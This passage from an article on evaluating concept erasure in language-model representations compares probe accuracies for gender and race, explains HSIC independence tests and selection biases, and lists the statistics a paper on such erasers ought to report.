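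| Result for gender | Accuracy | Baseline | 90% interval for residual accuracy | Accuracy with equal classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, main comparison | about 56% | 53.7% | 2.0 to 2.6 pp | 55.2% |
| The same method, strongest setting | 54.7% | 53.7% | 0.7 to 1.2 pp | 53.5% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 53.5% | 2.1 to 2.7 pp | 55.2% |
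| LEOPARD, keeping 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 53.5% | 0.3 to 0.9 pp | 52.8% |

Two of the four results would pass with a margin of 2 percentage points on raw accuracy, but none would pass on a balanced test set. Readers should therefore look for balanced accuracy or AUROC when the classes are unequal.

LEOPARD's weaker result was for race on a balanced set of tweets, where the probe reached 57.2% accuracy. With about 7,900 test tweets, the 90% interval for residual accuracy is 6.3 to 8.1 percentage points. LEOPARD acknowledges that its linear edits work less well here and that removing more dimensions also removes useful information.

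*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* trains each probe three times and reports the highest accuracy, which makes the eraser look worse. It also trains the eraser with five random seeds and reports the run with the best balance of usefulness and leakage, which biases the scores in the eraser's favor. Other kinds of probe scored between 54.3% and 56.8% on gender, so the highest score was 3.1 percentage points above the baseline.

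### What a test of independence can add

Because probes can miss a leak, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* also tests directly whether the erased representations depend on the concept. It runs this test for race in two Twitter datasets, but not for gender. The test uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures how strongly the similarity between two records' representations is related to whether their labels match. With a suitable measure of similarity, the true HSIC is zero only if the representation and the concept are independent.

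The researchers calculate HSIC on held-out tweets, then shuffle the labels 500 times to see what values arise by chance. They repeat the test on 20 separate samples of each size.

| Tweets per sample | Samples that rejected independence, first dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

If the representations were independent of race, each test would reject independence about 5% of the time. Ten or more rejections in 20 tests would happen about once in 100 million attempts, so the larger samples show that some information about race remains. The first row has zeros because 1,000 tweets were too few to detect it. If the researchers had stopped at 1,000 tweets, they could have reported 20 tests with no sign of dependence. Instead they report all three sizes and conclude that detecting the remaining dependence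 takes thousands of tweets.

The test doesn't show how useful the remaining signal is to an attacker, because HSIC doesn't convert directly to accuracy. The researchers do limit how large it could be relative to the original, by comparing the upper end of a 90% interval for HSIC after erasure with the lower end before it. HSIC fell at least 84-fold in one dataset and at least 67-fold in the other. That is strong evidence of a large reduction, but a small fraction of a strong signal can still be useful. In the first dataset, a nearest-neighbour probe still beat the baseline by about 7 percentage points.

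### Stopping when the probe reaches chance

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* keeps editing until the probe's accuracy is close to the majority share, and treats that point as full erasure. Stopping at the first low score creates the same kind of bias as picking the best round, because a lucky score can end the editing early. The paper partly offsets this by trying several nonlinear probes and reporting the highest accuracy. It also repeats the whole procedure five times. Its plots place the majority share at the origin, which makes the trade-off with usefulness easy to see, but a reader can't reliably measure a difference of 1 pp from them.

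There is also a theoretical reason to expect full erasure. Obliviator reduces HSIC, and an HSIC of zero means that the representation and the concept are independent. But Obliviator, like LEACE, is fitted to a finite sample, and an HSIC near zero on that sample doesn't guarantee an HSIC near zero on new people.

The comparison with older erasers is better supported. On BERT models already fine-tuned for the permitted task, the best competing methods left probes 12 to 14 pp above chance, while Obliviator brought probes close to chance. As with MANCE++, the evidence supports the claim that the new eraser removes much more than the older ones, but it does not establish that the eraser removes everything.

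### What a paper should report

For the biographies example, a report that others can check might read: "We tested the probe chosen on validation data on 4,000 held-out people, half of them women, with one biography each. It classified 2,036 correctly (50.9%, 90% interval 49.6% to 52.2%). This is inconclusive for our planned margin of 2 percentage points. The smallest margin at which the result would pass the equivalence test is 2.2 points."

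The paper should also give:

- The number of test records in each class, and the number of separate people or documents they came from.
- The probe's right and wrong answers in each class. These four counts give the accuracy, the balanced accuracy and the share of people who got each label, so they would show whether a score at the baseline came from a constant answer.
- The baseline and how the researchers calculated it.
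- The kinds of probe tried, the number of labels used to train them, and whether the eraser had used the same records.
- The data used to choose the eraser's step, seed and settings, and the number of versions compared.
- The same probe's score before erasure and the smallest planted leak it could detect.
- The margin, the reason for it and when the researchers fixed it.

It is even better to publish the probe's score and the label for each test record, with an anonymous identifier for the person. Outsiders could then calculate AUROC, account for several records coming from the same person, and apply a different margin without retraining anything.
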